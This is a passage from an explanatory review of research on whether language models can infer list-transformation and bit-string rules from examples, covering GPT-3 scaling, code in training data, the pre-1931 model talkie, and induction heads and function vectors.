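| 1.3 billion | 14% | 51% | 51% | 16% | 34% | 34% |
| 6.7 billion | 19% | 47% | 54% | 12% | 23% | 27% |
| 175 billion | 31% | 48% | 58% | 11% | 23% | 29% |

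On the original eight programs, accuracy rose steadily with model size only after the models had seen all the examples. This pattern disappeared at temperature 1, where the scores were 47%, 56%, 51% and 55%. On the 300 programs, the second-smallest model was the most accurate when given extra examples, and accuracy on the witness sets fell with every increase in size.

The effect of model size is clearer on the easiest programs than in the averages. After all the examples, the four models, from smallest to largest, scored 57%, 65%, 70% and 75% on the five programs with one or two instructions. On the 150 programs with seven or eight instructions, they scored 25%, 28%, 21% and 22%. Larger models were better at inferring simple rules from enough examples, but size didn't help with the long programs.

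Guessing probably accounts for much of the smallest model's high scores. Always printing 0 would score 55% on the two simplest of the original eight programs. The smallest model scored 55%, 58% and 55% on them as it saw more examples, while the largest rose from 80% to 100%. On the longest of the 300 programs, the smallest model scored 21% from the witness sets and the largest scored 10%. Repeating a common output may explain the difference, although the study's own baseline for repeated outputs scored only 4%, which seems too low.

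Mixing easy and hard questions can also produce a curve that stays flat and then rises sharply. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped the questions in several tasks by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when scores on the easy questions started improving again. The GPT-3 results don't follow this pattern exactly, but they are also misleading unless easy and hard programs are separated.

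In BIG-bench, performance on P3 programs rises smoothly with model size. This is compatible with the reversals among four versions of GPT-3, because BIG-bench covers many more models over a much wider range of sizes.

### Predicting one score from others

If jumps in performance were unpredictable, past results should be of little use in forecasting them. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 BIG-bench scores from six model families and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, parameter count, task and number of examples in the prompt.

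The network explained more than 95% of the variation in scores it wasn't trained on, with a typical error below 5 percentage points. It did almost as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent (94%) as on the others (95%). One of the most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic known for a sudden jump in performance.

But this test was fairly easy. A model's score with two examples is easy to predict from its scores on the same task with one and three. And a jump in one model family's performance on a task suggests that another family's will jump too. In a harder test, Ye and colleagues hid every result for certain combinations of model family and task. The network's training data still included each family on other tasks and each task with other families. In this test, the network's predictions explained 86% of the variation in scores.

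Larger models were harder to predict, and the network sometimes predicted jumps that didn't happen. Ye and colleagues mostly tested combinations of familiar models and tasks, not models larger than any in the data. Their results show that jumps follow patterns shared between models, but not that anyone could have predicted the first jump.

### Larger models last longer

Most of these scores measure both finding a rule and applying it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested only the ability to apply one. Models were given the rule and a table that assigned a number to each of several common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

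The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a short test would have shown little difference among them. But the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, got the total wrong more than half the time by turn 15.

The arithmetic is the same as for exact match. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can do with a 50% chance of no mistakes is:

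H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 7 steps when p is 0.90, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. A small increase in p can therefore make a very large difference to a long procedure.

Real models did worse than the formula implies because their accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues traced part of the decline to the models' own mistakes. When the researchers put wrong answers into the earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned before answering didn't. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning version, R1, could complete more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

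### The flat tasks of 2022 today

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models have since passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 of the more difficult BIG-bench tasks. The set includes word sorting and bracket matching. It also includes tracking shuffled objects and multistep arithmetic, two tasks on which every model was near chance in 2022. Models have probably improved on those two, because a model still at chance on both would need to average about 98% on the other 21 tasks to reach 90% overall.

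Kazemi and colleagues replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones. In the new word-sorting task, the alphabet can change, for example by swapping the letters r and p. In the new bracket task, the model has to find the first mistake in somebody else's attempt to close the brackets, rather than close them itself. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%.

These scores are harmonic means, which a few bad results pull down sharply. For example, the ordinary average of 90% and 10% is 50%, but their harmonic mean is 18%. The researchers also kept making each task harder until two reference models both scored below 70%, so low scores were partly intended. The results date from early 2025, and newer models would probably do much better.

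Evidence on the other two flat tasks is less direct because it comes from different tests than those in BIG-bench, but it suggests that models are no longer guessing on tasks of this kind. For program synthesis, each model that Dong and colleagues tested wrote a correct Python function for more than a third of the easiest tasks. In the closest result for key-value maps, Sinha and colleagues found that models with 8 billion parameters could look up a number and add it almost perfectly.

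Not all of this progress comes from size. Newer models have learned from more text, much more code and better-filtered data, and many have had extra training in reasoning. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, has less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3 but could beat it on a broad set of exam questions. In the study by Lin and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved many more list functions than DeepSeek-V3, though it is no larger.

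The leading companies now rarely publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't properly extend the 2022 curves of performance against model size. A fair test of size would use the same training data for every model. The choice of data clearly matters, since models trained on text from before 1931 improve only slowly as they get larger.

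## Did the models really learn this from natural language alone?

Nearly all the results so far come from models that also saw code in training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from web pages that happened to include some code, and Google deliberately put code into the training data of LaMDA and PaLM. The best evidence about training on text without code comes from talkie, a 2026 model trained on English from before 1931. Talkie can solve a few very simple Python problems after seeing examples, but nobody seems to have tested it on list functions or bit strings.

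### What was in the training data?

People use "natural language" for at least three kinds of training text. The first is a general collection that includes some code, though nobody chose it for that. The second is a general collection that somebody has tried to remove the code from. The third and purest is text written before computers existed, which can't contain code unless modern text was included by mistake.

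Nobody had removed code from the general text collections used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and GitHub, where programmers share code, was among the most common sites. About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and more pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI didn't report how much of either training set was code.

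T5 was trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Google removed every page containing a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in many programming languages but rare in prose. It also kept only lines that ended in punctuation such as a full stop or a question mark. Python code often has no curly brackets, but few of its lines end in a full stop, so the second filter should have removed most of it. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used the same collection in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* and think a little code probably got through.

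LaMDA and PaLM don't fit any of the three descriptions, because Google included code on purpose.

| Model | Main sources of text | Share of code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | web pages linked from Reddit | not stated |
| GPT-3 | web crawl, books, Wikipedia | not stated |
| T5 | web pages filtered to remove code | meant to be zero |
| LaMDA | public conversations, web pages, Wikipedia | 12.5% from programming sites |
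| PaLM | social media conversations, web pages, books | 5% source code from GitHub |
| talkie | books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931 | meant to be zero |

Source code made up 5% of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, or about 39 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues describe PaLM's data as having more code than LaMDA's, which is odd because LaMDA's share was higher, at 12.5%. They may have meant source code only, since LaMDA's share comes from tutorials and question-and-answer pages that mix code with a lot of prose.

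The BIG-bench curves for LaMDA and PaLM therefore don't show what a model can learn from natural language alone. GPT-3's results on programs in the P3 language are better evidence, but the model had seen an unknown amount of code. T5 had the cleanest data of the web-trained models, and Qian and colleagues tested it on copying and reversing. But they first trained it on 1,000 examples of the task, so their results don't show what it could have learned from a prompt.

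Text with the code removed still contains things that look like list functions. Web prose is full of numbered lists, league tables, price lists and worked sums. A multiplication table pairs inputs with outputs, as does a page of a phrasebook. Someone who reads "one dog, two dogs; one cat, two cats; one horse," and continues with "two horses" has done something very like a few-shot task. Even a model trained on text with no code at all would have had a lot of practice continuing such patterns.

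### Had the models seen the rules before?

A model may also do well on a rule because that rule appeared in its training data. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* that this had probably happened with list functions. They compared selected rules from the List Functions dataset with pointer tasks they generated themselves. In a pointer task, one number in the input gives the position of the relevant values, and the solver has to apply a hidden function to those values.

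With four examples per rule, GPT-4 got 51% of the answers right on list functions but only 18% on pointer tasks. Text-Davinci-3, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, got 40% and 23%. With more examples, both models reached as much as 60% on list functions, but Text-Davinci-3 reached only 26% on pointer tasks. When asked for Python programs instead of direct answers, the two models again beat the others on list functions but not on pointer tasks. Gendron and colleagues inferred that the training data contained the list functions.

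This is a guess based on scores, since Gendron and colleagues couldn't inspect OpenAI's training data. The scores have another explanation, because the people Rule and colleagues tested also struggled when a number in the list acted as an instruction, and they hadn't memorised the dataset. So a model that had never seen either kind of task might also do better on list functions.

The effect of extra examples is also ambiguous, because they rule out alternatives and so should help a model whether it is recognising a familiar function or working out a new one.

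"The functions were in the training data" could also mean two things. The weaker claim is that the data contained programs or descriptions for common operations such as reversing, sorting and summing, which is almost certainly true for any model trained on code. The stronger claim is that the data contained the List Functions dataset itself, with its examples and answers. This is very unlikely for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because their training text predates Rule's 2020 thesis, but it is a real possibility for models trained after BIG-bench put the rules online.

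Rule G, which picks out five elements and inserts a 4, helps separate these claims. It is too arbitrary to count as a common operation, so a model that solves it has either worked it out from the examples or seen the dataset.

The dataset totals suggest that models can do more than recognise common functions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 190 of the 250 rules. Even if it already knew all 100 rules in the two simpler subsets, it must have solved at least 90 of the 150 difficult ones. Some of those may also be familiar operations, but many are arbitrary combinations. This is evidence only against the weaker claim, that models recognise common functions, because R1 came out in 2025 and could have seen the published answers.

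Testing the models on new rules would settle the question, and such rules are easy to make. You can choose five different elements from the first seven and arrange them in 2,520 ways. The fixed number can be any of ten digits in any of six places, which gives 151,200 rules of the same form as G. One of them returns the second, third and first elements, then a 6, then the seventh and fifth, so that [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1] becomes [7, 8, 1, 6, 1, 5]. A model that can find G but not rules like this one has probably memorised G.

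The bit-string results are less likely to be affected by this problem. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues drew their programs at random, and most P3 programs perform operations that no one would write about. The simplest programs are the exception, because operations such as "print the first character" are common in any programming language. GPT-3 also did best on these programs.

### What happens when researchers add code?

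Comparing existing models can't show how much code helps, because the models differ in too many other ways. For example, a code-trained version of a model is usually the original with extra training, so it has been trained on more data overall. Petty and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch, all with 374 million parameters, on different mixtures of C4 and code from GitHub. They trained five models on each mixture, each from a different random starting point.

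They mixed the two in two ways. In the competitive setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less ordinary language. The share of code went from zero to 90%. In the additive setting, every model saw the same 132 billion tokens of language, and the researchers added code on top. If m is the share of code, then:

total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m)

At 50% code, the total is 264 billion tokens. Models might improve in this setting because they train for longer, so Petty and colleagues also trained models on the same totals using only language.

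They then trained each model a little further on three tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. In COGS, the model turns an English sentence into a logical formula, and COGS-vf is the same test with simpler formulas. In the third test, the model turns an active sentence into a passive one. The test sentences put known words or phrases in positions where the model hasn't seen them before. Separately, the researchers gave the models BIG-bench questions without any examples, leaving out the tasks about code.

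Petty and colleagues summarised each result with a straight line that predicts accuracy from the share of code. The table shows what those lines predict for no code and for 50% code. The two columns start from slightly different values because the researchers fitted the lines separately, so small differences mean little.

| Test | Code replaces language | Code comes on top |
|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, new sentence structures | 19% → 26% | 16% → 24% |
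| One-digit arithmetic | 38% → 41% | 37% → 46% |
| Five-digit arithmetic | 25% → 31% | 19% → 39% |
| Active to passive | 89% → 69% | 78% → 64% |
| General knowledge | 25% → 20% | 24% → 19% |
| Common part of several words | 36% → 32% | 35% → 32% |

Code helped most where the answer was a formula or a number. On COGS-vf, the extra data alone can't explain the gain, since models given the same amount of extra language instead of code got slightly worse. Petty and colleagues also checked whether code had taught the models to close their brackets. In most cases, the brackets in the formulas balanced as often as they did without code, or slightly less often. The models had instead become better at putting the right words in the right places in the formula. On the original COGS, however, accuracy on new sentence structures stayed close to zero whatever the mixture of code and language.

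In arithmetic, the gain from code grew with the number of digits. When code replaced language, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. These questions were multiple choice, and the example Petty and colleagues print has seven options, including "banana" and "house". A model that rules those two out and guesses would score 20% on average. The five-digit scores without code are close to that, so code may have helped the models pick a number of plausible size rather than multiply.

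Turning active sentences into passive ones is the task most relevant to list functions, and it is where training on code had its worst result. The model has to rearrange the parts of a sentence, so that "our vultures admired her walrus" becomes "her walrus was admired by our vultures". This is much like a list function that swaps the ends of a list and inserts something in the middle. Training on code made the models worse at this task in both settings. Models trained on the same amount of extra language also got somewhat worse, but not by as much. Code improved the models' ability to produce formal output, but it doesn't seem to give a model a general skill at rearranging sequences.

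Across all the BIG-bench tasks, code increased the spread of results. In the competitive setting, the best-performing quarter of multiple-choice tasks gained more from code than chance would explain (p = 0.006), but the average change wasn't statistically significant. A few of the losses are tiny. Petty and colleagues list a test of implied meaning among the tasks that code harmed, but performance on it trends slightly upward in the additive setting.

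None of this measures few-shot prompting directly. The models had either extra training on the task or no examples at all, and they were about half the size of the GPT-2 that Jaimovitch-López and colleagues tested. Petty and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Mueller and colleagues in which models trained on code were better at learning grammar rules from examples in the prompt, the opposite of the result for passive sentences. They also cite work by Kim and colleagues in which code helped models track changing objects. So code could plausibly help with list functions, but nobody has varied the amount of code in the training data and measured the effect on list functions.

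### A model from before computers

Filtering always leaves some doubt, so Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used text from before there was any code to filter out. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They call talkie a "vintage language model", a term they take from the researcher Owain Evans.

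The researchers also trained a twin of Talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but removing questions that wouldn't have made sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. The two were similar on basic language understanding and work with numbers, so weak English or arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason for any large difference in programming.

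The programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description in English, and the model has to write the rest. Levine and colleagues put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, because a model whose training text ends in 1930 would otherwise have no Python to learn from. The model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one was correct.

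This is a generous way to score. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is:

1 − (1 − p)^100

With 100 attempts allowed and only one correct answer needed, a model that is right once in a thousand attempts solves the problem about 10% of the time. The figure rises to 63% for a model that is right once in a hundred attempts, and to 95% for one that is right three times in a hundred. The measure is useful for detecting an ability that has barely begun to appear, which is what Levine and colleagues were looking for. It is a poor guide to whether the model would be right on its first attempt, which is what most of the studies of list functions score.

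The researchers tested a series of vintage models and their modern twins, varying the training computation by a factor of roughly a thousand. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with more computation, and stayed far below the modern ones at every level. The modern models also did poorly at programming. The published chart's scale ends at 25%, so even the best of them probably solved only about a quarter of the problems.

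Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the ability is still far from notable.

The slow rise still suggests that a model with no code in its training data can learn a little of a completely unfamiliar notation from a few examples. But the large gap doesn't measure the effect of code alone, because modern web text also has different subjects and layouts and no scanning errors. A third model, trained on web pages with the code filtered out, would show how much of the gap comes from code.

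HumanEval also doesn't test whether a model can find a hidden rule, because each problem describes in English what the function should do. The model has to infer from examples how Python works and then write a known rule in Python. With list functions and P3 programs, the notation is trivial but the model isn't given the rule.

### One plus sign

The most striking of talkie's answers concerns a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes it. The central part of the encoding function is:

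`((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")`

Here `ord` gives the number that a computer uses for a character, such as 97 for a and 98 for b. The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, which takes the count back to a after z. Talkie copied the whole function and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`.

| Step | Encode c | Decode h | Encode x | Decode c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the character | 99 | 104 | 120 | 99 |
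| Add 5 to encode, subtract 5 to decode | 104 | 99 | 125 | 94 |
| Subtract 97 | 7 | 2 | 28 | −3 |
| Remainder after dividing by 26 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Add 97 | 104 | 99 | 99 | 120 |
| Letter | h | c | c | x |

The last column works only because Python's convention gives 23 as the remainder when −3 is divided by 26. In C, the remainder would be −3 and the letter c would decode to the symbol ^. Talkie had no information about which convention applied, so it took a little luck for one change to be enough.

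Levine and colleagues think that this answer "suggests an understanding of inverse functions", or functions that undo one another. Some evidence supports this. The line contains three plus or minus signs outside the brackets of `ord`, and talkie changed the only one that makes the function correct when changed. It also had the information it needed to choose well, because the function should decode, according to the description, and books from before 1931 contain plenty about secret codes and about subtraction as the reverse of addition.

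But with 100 attempts, a model that understood nothing could find the same answer. Imagine one that usually copies the example exactly, but in one attempt out of ten flips one of the three signs at random. Each attempt then has a one in 30 chance of being correct, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct is:

1 − (29/30)^100 ≈ 97%

If the model flipped a sign in one attempt in a hundred, it would still succeed 28% of the time. Levine and colleagues also picked this example from all the problems the model solved, and each problem's tests had already filtered out the failures.

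The failed attempts would be more informative than the successful one. If talkie changed the sign before the 5 to a minus in 40 attempts and changed one of the other signs in only two, random editing would be an unlikely explanation. If it changed all three signs about equally often, the success would mean very little.

A better test would be a cipher that can't be undone by changing a sign. For example, the Python expression `s[1:] + s[0]` moves the first letter of a word to the end, as the P3 program `>[o>]<[<]>o` does with bits. The expression `s[-1] + s[:-1]` undoes this by moving the last letter to the front. To write the second expression, a model would have to work out what the first one does, or at least have seen enough examples of both kinds to connect the two.

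### What gets into old text

A collection of text from before 1931 can still contain later material. A library may have misdated a book, or a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also had some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

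*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leakage by asking several vintage models about events from Wikipedia's timelines, including 1,025 that happened after talkie's cutoff. The chat version of talkie showed some real knowledge of about nine of these later events (0.9%), but it gave no fully correct answers with the right year. This is reassuring, but the test could easily miss leakage, because talkie gave fully correct answers for only 35% of the events from before its cutoff. It could have read about many later events without being able to recall them.

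Luo and colleagues also trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on text dated up to 1913, but it still learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced these two leaks to dates in the library catalogue. For journals and other series, the catalogue sometimes gave the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could count as published before 1913.

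The same mistake could let code into talkie's training data. Many scientific journals that started before 1931 later published articles about computing, and talkie's data include a large collection of library books that Luo and colleagues also used. Questions about historical events wouldn't detect the code. Even a tiny share of code would matter, because one ten-thousandth of talkie's training text is 26 million tokens, enough for 260 programming manuals of 100,000 tokens each.

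Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination "by construction", which is too strong given what they report about Roosevelt. If some code leaked into the training data, it would have made talkie look better at Python, so leakage could explain one or two of the successes but not why talkie did so badly.

The chat version has another source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach it to hold conversations, but then used Anthropic's Claude to grade its answers and to chat with it. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles. The version without chat training is therefore better for studying how a vintage model handles lists.

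Scanning errors affect the results in the opposite direction. The whole collection was scanned from paper, and the software that turned the pages into text made many mistakes. In one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City became "the Emerald Cit4". Better software exists, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts. In their experiments, models trained on the raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised that figure to 70%.

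It isn't entirely clear what the 70% means. If it means that training on the cleaned scans works as well as training on perfect text with 70% of the computation, fixing the scans would help talkie about as much as training it for 1.4 times as long. The vintage models improved so slowly with computation that this wouldn't come close to closing the gap in Python. But the average may understate the damage to the most relevant pages. Scanning software has the most trouble with complicated layouts, so tables and columns of figures, the parts of an old library that most resemble list functions, have probably suffered more than novels.

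### The test that is missing

Talkie is still among the largest models of its kind. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. In June, all the models listed on the project's Hugging Face account, talkie-lm, had 13 billion parameters. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using such models to study the human mind, still described talkie as one of the largest. No larger successor seems to have appeared since.

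Researchers have tested vintage models on common sense, school science, historical events and following instructions. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past. Of the models compared, talkie's base version gave the best-calibrated probabilities. None of these tests requires a model to find a rule that turns one list or bit string into another.

GPT-2 is a fair comparison for talkie. Luo and colleagues gave talkie and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the same multiple-choice tests. Talkie scored 50% on a test of common sense and GPT-2 XL scored 49%. On easy science questions, talkie scored 56% and GPT-2 XL scored 51%. A smaller GPT-2 has already been tested on the eight P3 programs, and the test items are published, so anyone could give talkie the same prompts. Talkie would also have to beat a learner that just repeats the most common output.

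The prompts would need careful wording. Luo and colleagues rewrote the common-sense questions in the style of the 1800s, turning "baking cookies" into "baking biscuits at the hearth", and GPT-2 XL's score fell from 48% to 41%. Two of the three vintage models improved by about four points, while talkie's score hardly changed. A layout with "Input:" and "Output:" on alternate lines is common on modern programming pages but would look strange in a book from 1930. If talkie failed with that layout, researchers should try one closer to an old arithmetic primer before concluding that it can't find the rule.

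## What inside the model could carry out these transformations?

Induction heads and function-vector heads could perform much of the computation behind these transformations. An induction head copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. Researchers have studied both mostly on single words and very short lists, so how a model carries out a rule like F, which repeats every element, is still partly guesswork. On some tasks, such as deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a model is also limited by how much it can compute before writing each token.

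### How attention works

The GPT models and most of the others tested on these tasks are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a small network that works on each token's vector separately. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

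For every token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query (what to search for), a key (what other tokens can match) and a value (the information to pass on). It compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token so far, then mixes the values v according to how well they match:

weight on token j = e^(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_i e^(q·k_i/√d)

output = Σ_j (weight on token j) × v_j

Here d is the length of the key. If the exponents for three tokens are 4, 0 and 0, the weights are about 96%, 2% and 2%, so the head copies almost entirely from one token. If the exponents are equal, the head takes a plain average.

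### An induction head on a short list

*What Survives the Reset*, a November 2026 study by Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, traces an induction circuit on the sequence "a b c a b". The table shows the same pattern with the numbers 3 8 5 3 8, where the next number should be 5.

| Position | Token | What an earlier head has added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | nothing |
| 2 | 8 | "preceded by 3" |
| 3 | 5 | "preceded by 8" |
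| 4 | 3 | "preceded by 5" |
| 5 | 8 | "preceded by 3" |

A previous-token head adds the notes in the last column. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 has a query that matches "preceded by 8". Only position 3 has that note, so the head copies the token at position 3, which is 5. The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses what the previous-token head has written. It doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random tokens.

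*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in learning from the prompt, even in large models. Later experiments partly support this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

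On a few-shot prompt, though, an induction head alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose the examples are [7, 2, 5] → 7 and [3, 8, 1] → 3, and the new case is [6, 4, 9] →. The current token is the arrow, and the earlier arrows came before 7 and 3, so the head copies 7 or 3 instead of giving the correct answer, 6. This error would resemble GPT-3's tendency to repeat outputs from the examples on long P3 programs, though nobody seems to have checked whether induction heads caused that tendency.

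### Copying by position

A small change to the circuit makes it return the first element. The previous-token head has already marked 6 as "preceded by an opening bracket". A head at the arrow that attends to the most recent token with that mark would copy 6.

A head can also copy from a fixed distance. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so how well they match depends on the distance between tokens. Fittschen and colleagues built a previous-token head by hand using this fact. The main part of its score for a token Δ places back is:

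score(Δ) = Σ_p A_p cos(θ_p(Δ − 1))

Each θ_p is a rotation speed and each A_p is a strength. All the cosines peak at Δ = 1, so the head copies from one place back. Replacing the 1 in the formula with a 3 would make the head copy from three places back.

Reversal doesn't fit this scheme. To reverse 7 2 5, a model starting at the arrow has to copy from one place back, then three, then five. It could instead match by content. After writing 5, it would find the 5 in the input and copy the token in its "preceded by" note, which is 2. But repeated elements would then cause trouble, as they did when T5 copied digits.

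Other rules need more than copying. For F, the model has to track whether it has already written an element once or twice. The sum or length of a list often doesn't appear in the input. For parity, both possible answers may be in the input, but the model needs every bit to choose between them.

### Function vectors

A model also needs some way to select the right operation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a candidate in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. Its training data, the Pile, include code from GitHub. The method works like this:

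1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving a word's opposite, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Pick the ten heads with the largest effect across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task of interest.

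The sum is the function vector. Todd and colleagues then added it to the last token's vector, about a third of the way through the layers, in prompts that contained no useful examples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
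|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours". Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers rather than containing the answer.

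Some of the tasks used lists, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Todd and colleagues made a vector for "capital of the last country" by arithmetic:

last capital = last item + capital of the first country − first item

This vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for the vector taken directly from examples of the task and 32% for GPT-J with ten examples in the prompt. So selecting an item and transforming it can be partly separate operations. But a vector built with the same arithmetic scored only 6% on translating the last word into French, compared with 45% for ten examples in the prompt. All these tasks return a single item, so they are weaker evidence about rules such as reversal, where the model has to select a different item at every step.

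### Which heads matter for few-shot prompting?

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

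This result and the 2022 paper's seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. The 2022 paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads do matter for that measure in larger models. Their own test used natural-language tasks, and induction heads may matter more for list functions, where a model often has to copy long stretches exactly.

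Induction heads could also matter indirectly, by helping models learn the more complex function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help in this way, but they didn't test the idea by preventing induction heads from forming.

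*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) took function vectors from different tokens in the prompt. The effective ones came almost only from the colon just before an answer, so the model seems to assemble its summary of the task when an answer is due rather than keep it available throughout the prompt.

### Is a function vector the rule itself?

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (February 2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found that a function vector that triggers "opposite" in a new prompt is less abstract than it looks, because it also contains a lot about the format of the prompts it came from. They tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which had seen plenty of code. Function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions, so they had almost nothing in common.

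Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task, whatever the format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The table shows the increases in probability, in percentage points, when they added each vector to a prompt that mixed opposites with French translation and ended with "salty".

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
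|---|---|---|
| Opposites in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Opposites in French | "su" (the start of "sucré") +31 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice opposites | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The concept vector is closer to an abstract rule, but it usually had a smaller effect when the formats matched, and it came from almost entirely different heads. Todd and colleagues had found function vectors fairly robust to format, but they tested only open questions with different labels and punctuation, and some ordinary sentences.

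In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied rules about numbers, which are closer to list functions. Wang gave Pythia models four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B, and had them label a fifth. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Switching off the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points; the largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%.

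Those scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give, so the models could barely do the task. Some prompts were also ambiguous. Wang's example labels 3,5 as A, 1,2 as B, 4,5 as A and 2,3 as B, then asks about 6,3. The intended rule is "A if the sum is above 7", which gives A. But "A if the second number is above 3", a rule from the same family, also fits all four examples and gives B. Some of the heads that seem to suppress the right answer may therefore be supporting another reasonable rule.

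### Why ordinary text produces induction heads

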